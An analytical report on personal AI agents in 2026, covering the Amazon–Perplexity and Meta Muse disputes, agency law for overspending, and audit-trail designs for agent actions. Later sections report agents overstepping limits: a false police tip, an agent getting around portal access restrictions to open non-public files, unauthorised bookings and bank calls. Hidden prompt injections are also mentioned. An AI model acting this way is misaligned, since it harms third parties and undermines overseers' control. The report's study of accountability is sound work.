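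Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it would undermine the description of the software on which the August ruling rests.

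Perplexity asked Chesney to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, she indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The argument that only customers had access would not obviously cover employees. By 1 December she had removed parts of the suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). In May she had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

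### Meta's Muse and the access it asks for

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, on 8 September 2026. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Unlike OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer, Muse runs in Meta's cloud. Each person gets a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which has its own browser and holds both the agent and the person's data (Meta, 2026).

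Muse can connect to email, calendars, payments, restaurants and shops. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that if a service has a public programming interface, Muse uses it with credentials the user supplies. Otherwise, Muse operates the website through the browser. It asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, and a separate monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The National (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the launch that users choose which apps Muse can reach and can disconnect them at any time.

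Most OpenClaw users have nobody to run a checkpoint for them, and Muse gives them a checkpoint. Meta can place Sentinel where users' other software can't easily bypass it. But users have to trust Meta with their data and trust it to enforce their choices.

Critics soon questioned both. On 19 September Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., claimed that Muse was reading his private messages. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Meta disputes this, and that a Meta spokesman answered its questions by pointing to the company's posts on Muse's safety and security. If Aten is right, Muse read data without permission, which would be serious, but one user's report and a company's denial are not enough to establish whether it did.

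The second problem is better established. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle revealed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that could let malicious software already on the computer take control of the assistant. Meta quickly patched it, according to *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026). A virtual machine in the cloud offers little protection against this kind of attack, because the commands come through the owner's app. Malware that could read only a few files on the Mac might have used Muse to reach the owner's email.

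Employers face a different problem when staff keep company information on their own phones. An employee may have the right to connect her personal calendar to Muse but not her employer's customer list, and both may be on the same phone. Dominik Angerer, who runs the software company Storyblok, told IT Brew that employers should consider issuing company devices or putting personal ones on a VPN, which sends their traffic through a network the company controls.

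If the employee links her work mailbox to Muse, though, her mail goes straight from the provider to Meta's cloud, bypassing the VPN. The employer can control this better through the mail provider. Business mail services let administrators decide which outside applications may obtain tokens, so an employer can refuse Muse even if the employee has agreed to it. She could still photograph a document or copy it into a chat.

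### Amazon's block of 20 September

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the product. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin quotes Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said they should respect a business's decision not to take part.

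Amazon also complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon said Muse could reach account pages and order history, and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment on the block, but its launch announcement had addressed how Muse handles passwords. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta as saying that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them "without seeing them".

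The two companies' statements about credentials are compatible. Keeping a password away from the language model is a benefit, but Amazon objected to Muse storing the password at all, and Meta confirmed in its announcement that Muse does store it.

Meta also can't simply rely on Perplexity's victory, because Comet's requests came from the customer's own computer, while Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud and contacts Amazon directly from there. Cooley warned that agents that don't relay requests through the customer's computer carry more legal risk. Meta could answer that each virtual machine in effect belongs to one user, who directs it. Goldman points to a case about Cablevision's remote video recorders, in which the court held that customers who pressed the button made the copies stored on the company's equipment. A court might reason similarly about Muse's virtual machines, though a person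 who presses "record" decides more of what happens next than one who asks Muse to find a good scanner.

Amazon has interests on several sides of this dispute. Its advertising business, which depends on people looking at its pages, earned more than $68 billion in 2025, and it launched its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026. The Paypers notes that another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, purchases goods from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon wants Meta to follow the same rule. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, made the opposite choice from Amazon and confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform.

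Banks have taken a position similar to Amazon's. In October large financial institutions reported finding personal agents inside customers' online accounts, and one agent had called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. Vogel quotes JPMorgan Chase's chief executive as saying the bank would not admit unvetted outside agents, and Schwab's chief executive said the company was blocking them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared the data willingly and that the agents were not carrying out cyberattacks.

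### Gatekeepers that can ask for proof

A platform that blocks agents is using a route-based control, because the ban applies only on that platform. Muse can still buy the same scanner from a shop on Shopify. But a platform is better placed than a firewall to control agents, since it has access to the customer's account, order and payment method and can set conditions for using its service.

Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. That text is weak evidence of an agent's identity because it is easy to omit or copy, and signed web requests would be better. If Amazon also accepted on-behalf-of tokens, it could let an assistant compare prices without letting it buy, and could record what each customer had agreed to.

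Amazon asked Meta to remove Muse from the store altogether, so better proof would not necessarily have kept it there. Perplexity had reason to refuse the user-agent string because identifying its agent could also have led to exclusion. As long as identification leads mainly to exclusion, developers who identify their agents lose customers to those who don't. A service that wants honest identification has to offer something in return, such as access to prices and stock.

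Amazon has a better case for requiring AI agents to identify themselves than for a complete veto over them. A store has to investigate fraud and mistaken orders, and it can't do that well unless it can tell a customer from her software. The veto also protects Amazon's advertising revenue and its competing product. Still, a private business can usually choose how it deals with customers, and the Ninth Circuit left that power in place.

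### WhatsApp's terms and the competition cases

Meta was already restricting rival AI assistants on WhatsApp when Amazon excluded Muse. In October 2025 WhatsApp changed its terms for businesses that send messages through its programming interface. From 15 January 2026, the new terms barred AI providers from using the interface when an AI assistant was the main service on offer. A travel company could still use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

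Users had clearly consented here too, since anyone who messaged ChatGPT on WhatsApp had chosen to do so. Meta said it had built the interface for companies to serve their customers, and that general-purpose chatbots strained its systems. People could still reach rival assistants through the assistants' own apps and websites.

Competition authorities doubted that this was a sufficient reason. Italy's authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case the same month. Brazil's authority followed in January. In February the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures because, in its preliminary view, the policy could seriously and irreparably harm competition. Meta said in March that it would allow general-purpose chatbots in Europe for twelve months, for a fee.

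Competition law therefore limits how far a service can restrict S, the set of actions it permits. A small shop can generally exclude any software, but a dominant platform may have to admit its rivals' agents. It could presumably still require them to meet the same security rules as everyone else. Fees are harder to judge, because a high enough fee excludes a rival as effectively as a ban.

WhatsApp's business terms don't directly cover OpenClaw, which connects through a user's own account as an additional device. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages, so it can't compare what an agent sends with what its owner asked for. It can see which software connects and how an account behaves, and it can suspend an account that uses unofficial software, but that also locks out the owner. Telegram issues separate accounts for bots and labels them in chats, so it can cut off the assistant alone. Neither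 platform can tell from this whether the owner authorised a particular message.

Meta's position changed when it launched Muse. It now offers Muse inside WhatsApp, where it decides which rival assistants may enter. It also sends Muse into other companies' services, and has no objection in principle to doing so.

### When an agent's act binds its principal

Even where a service admits an agent, the agent may do something its user never wanted. Agency law has long dealt with this problem among people. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of US common law, provides three main ways in which an agent's act can bind a principal:

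- Under actual authority, the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act.
- Under apparent authority, a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did.
- Through ratification, the principal accepts an unauthorised act afterwards, knowing the important facts.

An agent who exceeds her actual authority may have to compensate the principal. If the principal isn't bound, the agent may owe the third party instead.

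These rules don't apply directly to software. A comment in the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool fits this view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, similarly allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

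The user of a tool therefore tends to bear the consequences of its mistakes, and so do companies. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and made the airline compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Vogel reports that California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

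Intent is harder to assign. Many statutes depend on what a person knows or intends, so courts may have to decide whose knowledge and intent to attribute to an agent's actions, according to the law firm Shumaker. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this question in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the winning trader's software, because the software could only follow the rules he had given it. He had not known such a mistake would occur, so the trades stood.

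That approach suits software whose behaviour someone has fixed in advance, but a shopping agent may choose a seller that neither its user nor its developer had considered. It makes sense to rely on the user's general intent to buy a scanner when deciding who is a party to the purchase. But where a crime requires intent, it would be unfair to treat her as intending a method of getting a discount that she knew nothing about.

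Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses agency law and the economics of principals and agents to explain why delegating to software is risky. Like a human agent, an AI agent has more information than the principal, has discretion, may not be loyal and may pass work to others. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies are less suited to software. An employer can influence an employee through bonuses, the threat of dismissal or her concern for her reputation, but these don't work on software in the same way. Monitoring is also difficult when an agent makes decisions faster than people can review them, for reasons they can't easily interpret. Kolt therefore favours making agents' activities more visible and holding the people and companies responsible for them liable.

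In *Responsible AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) are more confident. They argue that the ways programs interact can be used to discipline AI agents, and that this may work better than the rules for human agents. A payment service, for example, can check every charge by the same standard. They would also keep responsibility with humans and give AI agents no legal personhood.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Desai and Riedl are persuasive about limits a machine can measure, such as an amount or a list of payees. Kolt's concern is more serious where the principal relies on the agent's judgement, because a payment service can't tell whether a $370 scanner was a good choice.

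### A purchase above the limit

The owner in the running example told her assistant to spend no more than $400 on a scanner. The table applies ordinary US principles to a purchase that exceeds this limit. The answers for software are less certain, since courts have decided few such cases.

| What happens | If a human assistant had bought it | With a software assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It orders a $520 scanner from a shop that doesn't know the limit | The owner is probably bound if her own conduct gave the shop reason to believe the assistant had authority | She is probably bound, because the order came from her tool and her account |
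| It orders the same scanner from a shop that has received her $400 mandate | She is not bound, because the shop knew the limit | She has a strong argument that she is not bound |
| It buys scanners for $370 and $350 from two shops, each with a valid mandate | Both purchases probably bind her | Both probably bind her, unless the payment company refuses the second |
| She learns the price of the $520 scanner and keeps it | She has ratified the purchase | She would find it hard to dispute the purchase |

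A mandate thus affects her legal position as well as the shop's technical check. An instruction she gives only to the assistant is a secret limit, and a shop that had no reason to suspect it can usually enforce the sale. Once the shop has received the limit, it can no longer claim that it reasonably believed the assistant was allowed to spend $520.

Vogel recounts a real case that resembles the first row. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant with those instructions would have lacked actual authority to book, but the restaurant apparently had no way of knowing that. Yeh would have a better claim against the company that supplied Instinct, subject to what its terms say about mistakes.

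The owner might instead ask her card company to reverse the charge. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if another person used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. An assistant is not a person under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA, and she gave it the card herself. The card company could reasonably treat the $520 charge as her own.

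Some companies now cover part of this gap by contract. Meta's Muse agent can pay with a single-use card from Link, a Stripe payment service. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Meta calls Muse the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. A single-use card keeps the shop from charging the owner again, but the first charge can still be too high unless the card also enforces her spending limit.

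Her claim against the assistant's supplier would differ from her dispute with the shop. She would have to show that she set a $400 limit and that the assistant exceeded it, while the supplier might say that she approved the higher price in a prompt. Both would need a record of the instruction and the approval that the other side couldn't have altered.

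## Audit trails from instruction to action, May to November 2026

In the dispute over the $520 scanner, the shop has an order from the owner's account and the card company has a charge, but neither knew about her $400 limit. The fullest record is the assistant's transcript, which is stored on her laptop. She could have edited it, so the supplier has little reason to trust it.

### What a payment log leaves out

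Programmers write most logs to find out whether software worked. A payment service might record the purchase like this:

```
2026-12-04 16:02:11  shopping-agent  create_payment  520.00 USD  OK
```

The entry shows that the payment ran, but "shopping-agent" is only the name of a credential that many users' tasks may share. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives the example of an agent that processes expense reports with one fixed key. The log shows that the agent's account called the expenses system, but not whose expense report led to the call.

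Audit trails from instruction to action used to matter less because investigators could usually assume that whoever logged in had made the decision. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a workshop where participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents undermine that assumption.

More detailed logging at the payment service would not help much, because the decision was made elsewhere. The owner gave her instruction in a chat app, the model planned the purchase on a provider's servers, and any approval came from her phone. Each system numbers its events separately. An investigator who obtained all the logs would have to match them by time and amount, which is feasible for the purchase of one scanner but not for an agent that makes hundreds of small payments.

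Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* lists what an investigator would need, including the permissions in force at the time, the reason the system allowed the action, and what the agent had read beforehand. What the agent had read matters because a hidden instruction on a web page could have led the assistant to buy the more expensive scanner. A log of tool calls would show the purchase but not what caused it.

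### Separate records with a shared context

In May 2026 two engineers, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, proposed a way to connect these logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, have every participant record its own part in a task, so that nobody has to rely on one central observer. The September version of their draft describes four types of record:

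- Interaction records contain the user's instructions, the agent's replies, and any approvals or refusals.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and on what conditions.
- Action records show what an agent did at a tool or service.
- Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed, for example when the user approved a wider grant or withdrew one.

An audit context travels with each request and links the records. It includes a trace ID, which stays the same throughout the task, and a parent ID, which identifies the event that led to this one. It also identifies the agent and the person it acts for. Software can put this information in an access token or in the headers of a web request. A simplified action record for the scanner might be:

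```
{
  "event_id": "act-3",
  "trace_id": "scanner-81",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "actor": "assistant-laptop",
  "on_behalf_of": "owner-17",
  "action": "buy scanner, 520.00 USD",
  "authorization": "buy scanner, max 400.00 USD"
}
```

An auditor can follow "int-1" back to the owner's instruction and check for an authorisation transition that raised the limit before the purchase.

The draft's sample records show, probably unintentionally, how such an audit would work. They share a trace ID, so they appear to describe one task. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although its own recorded permission covers only the calendar. At 10:02 the user approves writing to the calendar, two minutes after the agent did so. The samples are only meant to illustrate the format, but an auditor who found them in a real log would have two possible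 violations to investigate, though a badly set clock could explain the late approval.

The draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In one passage, the agent writes it, while in others it is written at the boundary where the action took effect, which would usually be the service. The service's version is much better evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that services should record the request they received, not the agent's account of it, because the agent is the party under investigation.

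They also want someone other than the agent's operator to store the records. Alternatively, each agent can keep its own records and send copies to the agents it deals with. That would suit a small business better than hiring an auditing company, and each side could compare its records with the other's.

### Finding the fault in a flight booking

In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. If she wants a refund, she has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

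Suppose she had asked for an economy seat on Friday for no more than $300, and the linked records showed this:

| Step | Who has a record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Her phone and her agent | Economy, Friday, up to $300 |
| Request to the agency | Her agent and the agency | Economy, Friday, up to $300 |
| Request to the airline | The agency and the airline | Any cabin, Friday, up to $2,000 |
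| Booking | The airline | Business class, Friday, $1,840, non-cancellable |

Let Cᵢ be the set of tickets that would satisfy the request at step i. The auditor looks for the first step where

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊄ Cᵢ

which means that the new request allows a ticket the previous one ruled out. Here that is the request to the airline, so the agency's agent was at fault. If the cabin and price limit had been missing from the request to the agency, the user's own agent would have dropped them. If the request to the airline had still specified economy for up to $300, the airline's agent would have booked the wrong ticket.

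The auditor needs both sides' records of each request. If only the user's agent had a record of sending the $300 limit, the agency could claim that the limit never arrived. A copy of the request that her agent signed and the agency stored would show whether it did.

The auditor should also look for an approval. The agency's agent may have found nothing for $300 and asked the user about the $1,840 ticket. If she saw the price and agreed, she has a weak case against the agency. If the prompt read only "Flight found. Book it?", her approval is little evidence that she accepted the price, so the record has to include what the screen displayed.

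The original instruction, "a cheap flight", is vague enough that all three agents could pass it on unchanged and still choose a business-class seat that was cheap for business class. The records would then show a poor decision but no broken limit. They would not establish who has to pay for the seat, which depends on the contracts and on agency law.

### Attestation and the public log

The agency has a motive to replace "any cabin" with "economy" in its records after the user complains. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose two optional protections, which can be used separately or together. Attestation provides evidence of which software or hardware produced a record. A transparency log, an append-only list that auditors can check, provides evidence of what the record contained at a given time.

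The simplest form of attestation is the agency's signature on its own record. A stronger form adds a report on the software that was running, and an independent verifier checks that report.

To use a transparency log, the agency signs the record and submits it, or just a hash of it, soon after the event. The log's operator adds the entry and returns a receipt. Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four records a, b, c and d, with H a hash function and ‖ meaning that one value follows another, the top of the tree is

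root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

The operator signs the root and publishes it. A receipt proving that c is in the log needs to contain only H(d) and H(H(a) ‖ H(b)). An auditor hashes the agency's copy of c, combines the hash with those two values and compares the result with the published root. If the agency has changed even one character, the roots don't match. Each proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

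A dishonest log operator could show one tree to the agency and another to the user. To catch this, independent witnesses can record and compare the signed roots, or the agency can register each record with several logs. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a network gateway, announced in September 2026, that records the calls it allows and refuses. It submits hashes of its logs so that outside witnesses can detect a rewritten or shortened history, even if the customer controls the log and its signing key. The announcement is from the vendor, and the records cover only traffic that passes through the gateway.

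The log makes it hard to deny a record later, but the record could have been false when the agency registered it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

### The proposal at the IETF

The two engineers submitted the first version of their draft on 18 May 2026 and asked several IETF mailing lists for comments. On 22 May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a Birds-of-a-Feather session, with Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as co-proponents. According to the Internet Society's *Birds of a Feather (BoFs)*, the IETF often holds these sessions to find out whether there is enough clarity and interest to form a working group. The request gave an estimated attendance of 100.

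The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, shortly before its Vienna meeting, and gave no reason in its public record of the decision. It did approve a session for the November meeting in San Francisco.

The charter proposed in May would have the group produce an architecture, common formats for audit records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on running such a system. It would leave governments and industry regulators to decide which actions companies must audit and how long they must keep records.

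According to the IETF's agenda, the November session had 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers presented use cases for ordinary users, for companies setting up cloud services, and for auditing audio and text. The rules excluded presentations of particular solutions. The session was due to end with questions to the participants. Whatever their answers, the IETF's leadership would still have to approve a charter before a working group could start.

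One objection from May concerned personal agents. Kieran Sweeney, who is building a product for delegating credentials to agents, described a consumer whose agent shops at many retail sites, including eBay and Shopify shops. Some sites such an agent uses may have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in. Those sites issue no access token that could carry the audit context, and a retailer may not know that an agent is involved.

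Sweeney asked for a receipt that an agent could attach to an action, whatever login the site uses, and for guidance on chains where one step relies on a cookie or an API key. The agent could, for instance, register a signed hash of each order just before submitting it. That would establish what the agent reported it was about to buy, and the shop's confirmation email would partly corroborate it. This evidence is weaker than a record from the shop, but most shops have no reason to create one until a standard is widely used.

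### What each party can see

The architecture assumes that someone at each step can record what happened. With a personal assistant, this depends on where the model runs and whether the chat app uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices in a conversation read the messages. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats this way, but Telegram doesn't for chats with bots, and Slack doesn't at all.

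Suppose the owner uses her phone to ask the assistant on her laptop to email the quarterly report to her accountant. The table applies when every connection also has ordinary web encryption and no employer decrypts the traffic.

| Party | Readable chat, hosted model | End-to-end encrypted chat, hosted model | End-to-end encrypted chat, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Everything the assistant's software saves, from instruction to result | The same | The same, but she has the only copy of the exchange with the model |
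| Chat platform | Text of instructions, approvals and replies; accounts and times | Accounts, times and approximate message sizes | Accounts, times and approximate message sizes |
| Model provider | Whatever the assistant sends it, including the instruction, files and tool results, and the model's replies | The same, because the laptop decrypts the chat first | Nothing |
| Network operator | Which servers the laptop contacts, when, and how much data it sends | The same | The same, minus the connections to the model provider |
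| Receiving service (her mail provider) | Account or token, recipient, email and attachment | The same | The same |

If she used a local model with a chat app without end-to-end encryption, the chat platform would be the only outside party that had her instruction.

In the first two arrangements, the model provider is the only outsider with both the instruction and the action the model proposed. If it keeps the conversation, its copy is useful evidence because the owner can't edit it. But the provider receives whatever her laptop sends, so it can't confirm that she wrote the instruction or that a tool result from the laptop is genuine. Running the model locally keeps her files from the provider, but it also means no outsider has a copy of the conversation.

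One-to-one WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted, and the sender's device attaches to each message a code computed with a secret key that the receiving device also has. A laptop that receives an instruction can therefore check that it came from the owner's phone, but the laptop could have computed the same code itself, so the saved message proves very little to a shop or a court.

The encryption also protects messages only until they reach the assistant. If the owner uses Meta's Muse in WhatsApp, Meta's servers have to process her text because Muse runs there. An employer with a decrypting proxy could read the email and the laptop's exchange with a hosted model, but not the text of a WhatsApp chat.

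### Edited and missing records

The owner controls the best record of the errand she gave her agent. OpenClaw keeps transcripts as files on her laptop, so she can open one and delete the line in which she approved the $520 scanner. A program could sign each line to guard against this, but the signing key would be on the same laptop, so she could edit the file and then have the program produce a valid signature for the new version.

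A transparency log would reveal her edit if the laptop had registered the approval at the time. Her edited version would not match the published root, and the supplier could prove that an earlier version existed. The log has only the hash, so someone would need a copy of the earlier text to learn what it contained.

Missing records are harder to detect if the laptop never created them. She could turn off logging before approving the purchase and turn it on again afterwards. Every record in the file would have a valid signature and a receipt, but the approval would be missing. A signature proves which key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer recorded everything. Numbering the records shows if someone has removed one, but an event that was never recorded leaves no gap in the numbers.

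Auditors usually discover an omission through another party's records. If the shop's order includes a trace ID and a parent ID, an auditor can look up the parent event in the owner's log and find that it is missing. This works only if the assistant identified itself to the shop. If it used the owner's password and browser, the order looks like one she placed herself.

The supplier can also edit or omit records. It might keep the log entry that shows her approval and leave out the prompt that displayed the wrong price. Each side should therefore receive the other's records, or at least their hashes, while the task is running, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute.

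### What secure hardware adds

Many laptops have a security chip that can report which software started on the machine. As the laptop boots, each program measures the next one by computing its hash, and the chip combines the hash with a value it already holds:

R_new = H( R_old ‖ H(program) )

Software can add to this value but can't set it directly, so the final value depends on every program that ran and the order in which they started. A remote check then takes four steps:

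1. A verifier sends the laptop a random number, so that the laptop can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip signs the random number and the current value with a key that never leaves it.
3. The verifier compares the value with a list of values for software it accepts.
4. If they match, the verifier issues a signed result, which the laptop attaches to its audit records.

An owner who replaced the recording program with one that hides approvals would fail this check if the system measured the program. A thief who copied the owner's log files couldn't produce new records from another computer, because the key would still be in the owner's chip.

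On a personal laptop, the measurements usually cover the operating system but not the programs a user starts later. OpenClaw's users also change its settings, add-ons and instruction files all the time, so nobody could publish a list of acceptable measurements for every assistant. Measuring only a small recording program that sits between the agent and its tools would be more practical. But the owner could run a second copy of the agent that bypasses the recorder, and that copy's actions would not appear in the record.

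Attestation also doesn't show that the inputs were honest. An approved recorder will sign an instruction typed by someone who has picked up the owner's unlocked phone, and it will record a purchase caused by a hidden instruction. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when attestation is missing, so that an auditor can give those records less weight. Most records from home computers would currently lack attestation.

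The owner's phone may be more useful than her laptop's chip. A request for approval could appear on the phone with the seller and the price. When she confirmed it with her fingerprint, the phone's secure hardware would sign a hash of what the screen showed. The assistant on the laptop couldn't forge that signature, and a supplier that claimed she approved $520 would have to produce a signature covering $520. Phones already have the hardware for this, but an ordinary passkey prompt shows only the site she is signing in to and leaves out what she is about to buy.

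Companies and regulators would also have to accept such evidence. Biometric Update, summing up a discussion with NIST's Ryan Galluzzo this autumn, wrote that the market had ideas about how to deliver and trace evidence but still had to work out what evidence to require and when.

### What the records reveal

A complete audit trail for the quarterly report would include the owner's messages, parts of the report, her accountant's address and perhaps the model's reasoning. It would reveal far more about her firm than a mail log does. It would also contain information about her accountant and business partner, who may not know that an assistant is recording them.

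Kühlewind and Birkholz would therefore let the public log store only hashes and keep the contents elsewhere. A plain hash is not always enough. An approval may consist of the single word "yes", and anyone can hash likely replies until one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value s and registering

H( s ‖ "yes" )

The owner reveals s only to an auditor. She can later delete the text and s, which leaves a hash that is useless to anyone else. But the log would still show when something happened, and regular entries at midnight might reveal when her firm closes its accounts.

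The trace ID creates its own privacy risk because it connects the services that took part in a task. A booking agency and an airline could use it to combine what they know about a traveller, the kind of linking that worries Flanagan. Even without names, the IDs reveal roughly how many steps a task took and how it branched. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts.

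They propose giving each service a different identifier where the services don't need to compare records, or encrypting the shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it. When a request leaves an organisation, an opaque code could also replace the list of earlier participants. In the flight example, the airline would then receive a code from the agency and not learn who the traveller's agent was. But the auditor would have to ask the agency, which was at fault, to explain the code. It would be safer to give an independent auditor a sealed copy of the list when the agency makes the request.

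A full trail would be excessive for most tasks. An assistant that compares scanner prices doesn't need a permanent record of every page it reads. Payments, deletions and messages to other people are better candidates for a full trail, since somebody may later dispute them. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly reserve attestation and public registration for "consequential" records, though they don't say which records those are.

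### Records that nobody read in time

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes this case and other actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic had far better records than a home user, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

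Anthropic was running the model, so it presumably had the instruction, the model's output and the tool call from the start. The police had the tip, which ended up marked as spam. Together they had most of what Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture would collect, but nothing linked the two records. Apparently nobody at Anthropic looked at the relevant part of the log for two months, and the police had little reason to investigate spam.

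Detection times varied widely in other 2026 incidents. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a government review found the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring software detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

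The institute was quick because software was checking for a specific warning sign. People can't read everything agents produce. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board during the evaluation that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. A simple rule would have been enough to catch the police tip. If a model in a test submits a form on a website outside the test, the system should stop it or alert someone the same day.

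Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture for investigations after the event and left real-time enforcement out of scope. A shared format would still make automatic checks easier to write, since one rule could cover agents from several companies. The owner with an assistant on her laptop would probably get more use from a short daily list of emails sent, files deleted and money spent than from a complete transcript, because she might actually read the list.

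### A breach reported in Spain

In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026), the agent used a well-known language model to look for flaws in generic files, logged in and explored the application by itself. It then found a vulnerability that let it change personal data and read other people's invoices.

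The agency has not named the model or the companies involved, and it cautioned that the account came from the affected organisation and still needed analysis. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* reports that the agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, wrote about the case in a blog post on 14 September.

Commentators have disagreed about who was responsible. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* describes an agent that "went rogue". But Infobae reports that a person chose the target and started the agent, so on that account the agent was doing what its user wanted. In a statement quoted in Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (2026), the AEPD described the agent as an instrument that a third party had used to link the stages of the attack. It added that the use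 of a particular model didn't mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider, or that its developer had built it for malicious purposes.

The affected organisation's logs should show details such as which account the agent used, when it logged in and which records it changed. If the account belonged to a customer or employee, the logs would point to that person, who may have had nothing to do with the attack. The instruction that would reveal the attacker's purpose is in records on the attacker's side.

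Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture would not have filled this gap, because it depends on participants creating records and passing on the audit context, and an attacker has no reason to do either. The organisation could refuse requests without a trace ID, but that would also block people using ordinary browsers, and an attacker could invent an ID.

If the attacker used a hosted model, the model provider might still have the missing instructions and tool results, which investigators could match to the organisation's logs by time and content. Investigators would need to know which provider to ask and have the legal power to obtain the data. The provider's account details might lead to a person, or only to a stolen payment card. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider would have a copy, and investigators would have to find the computer.
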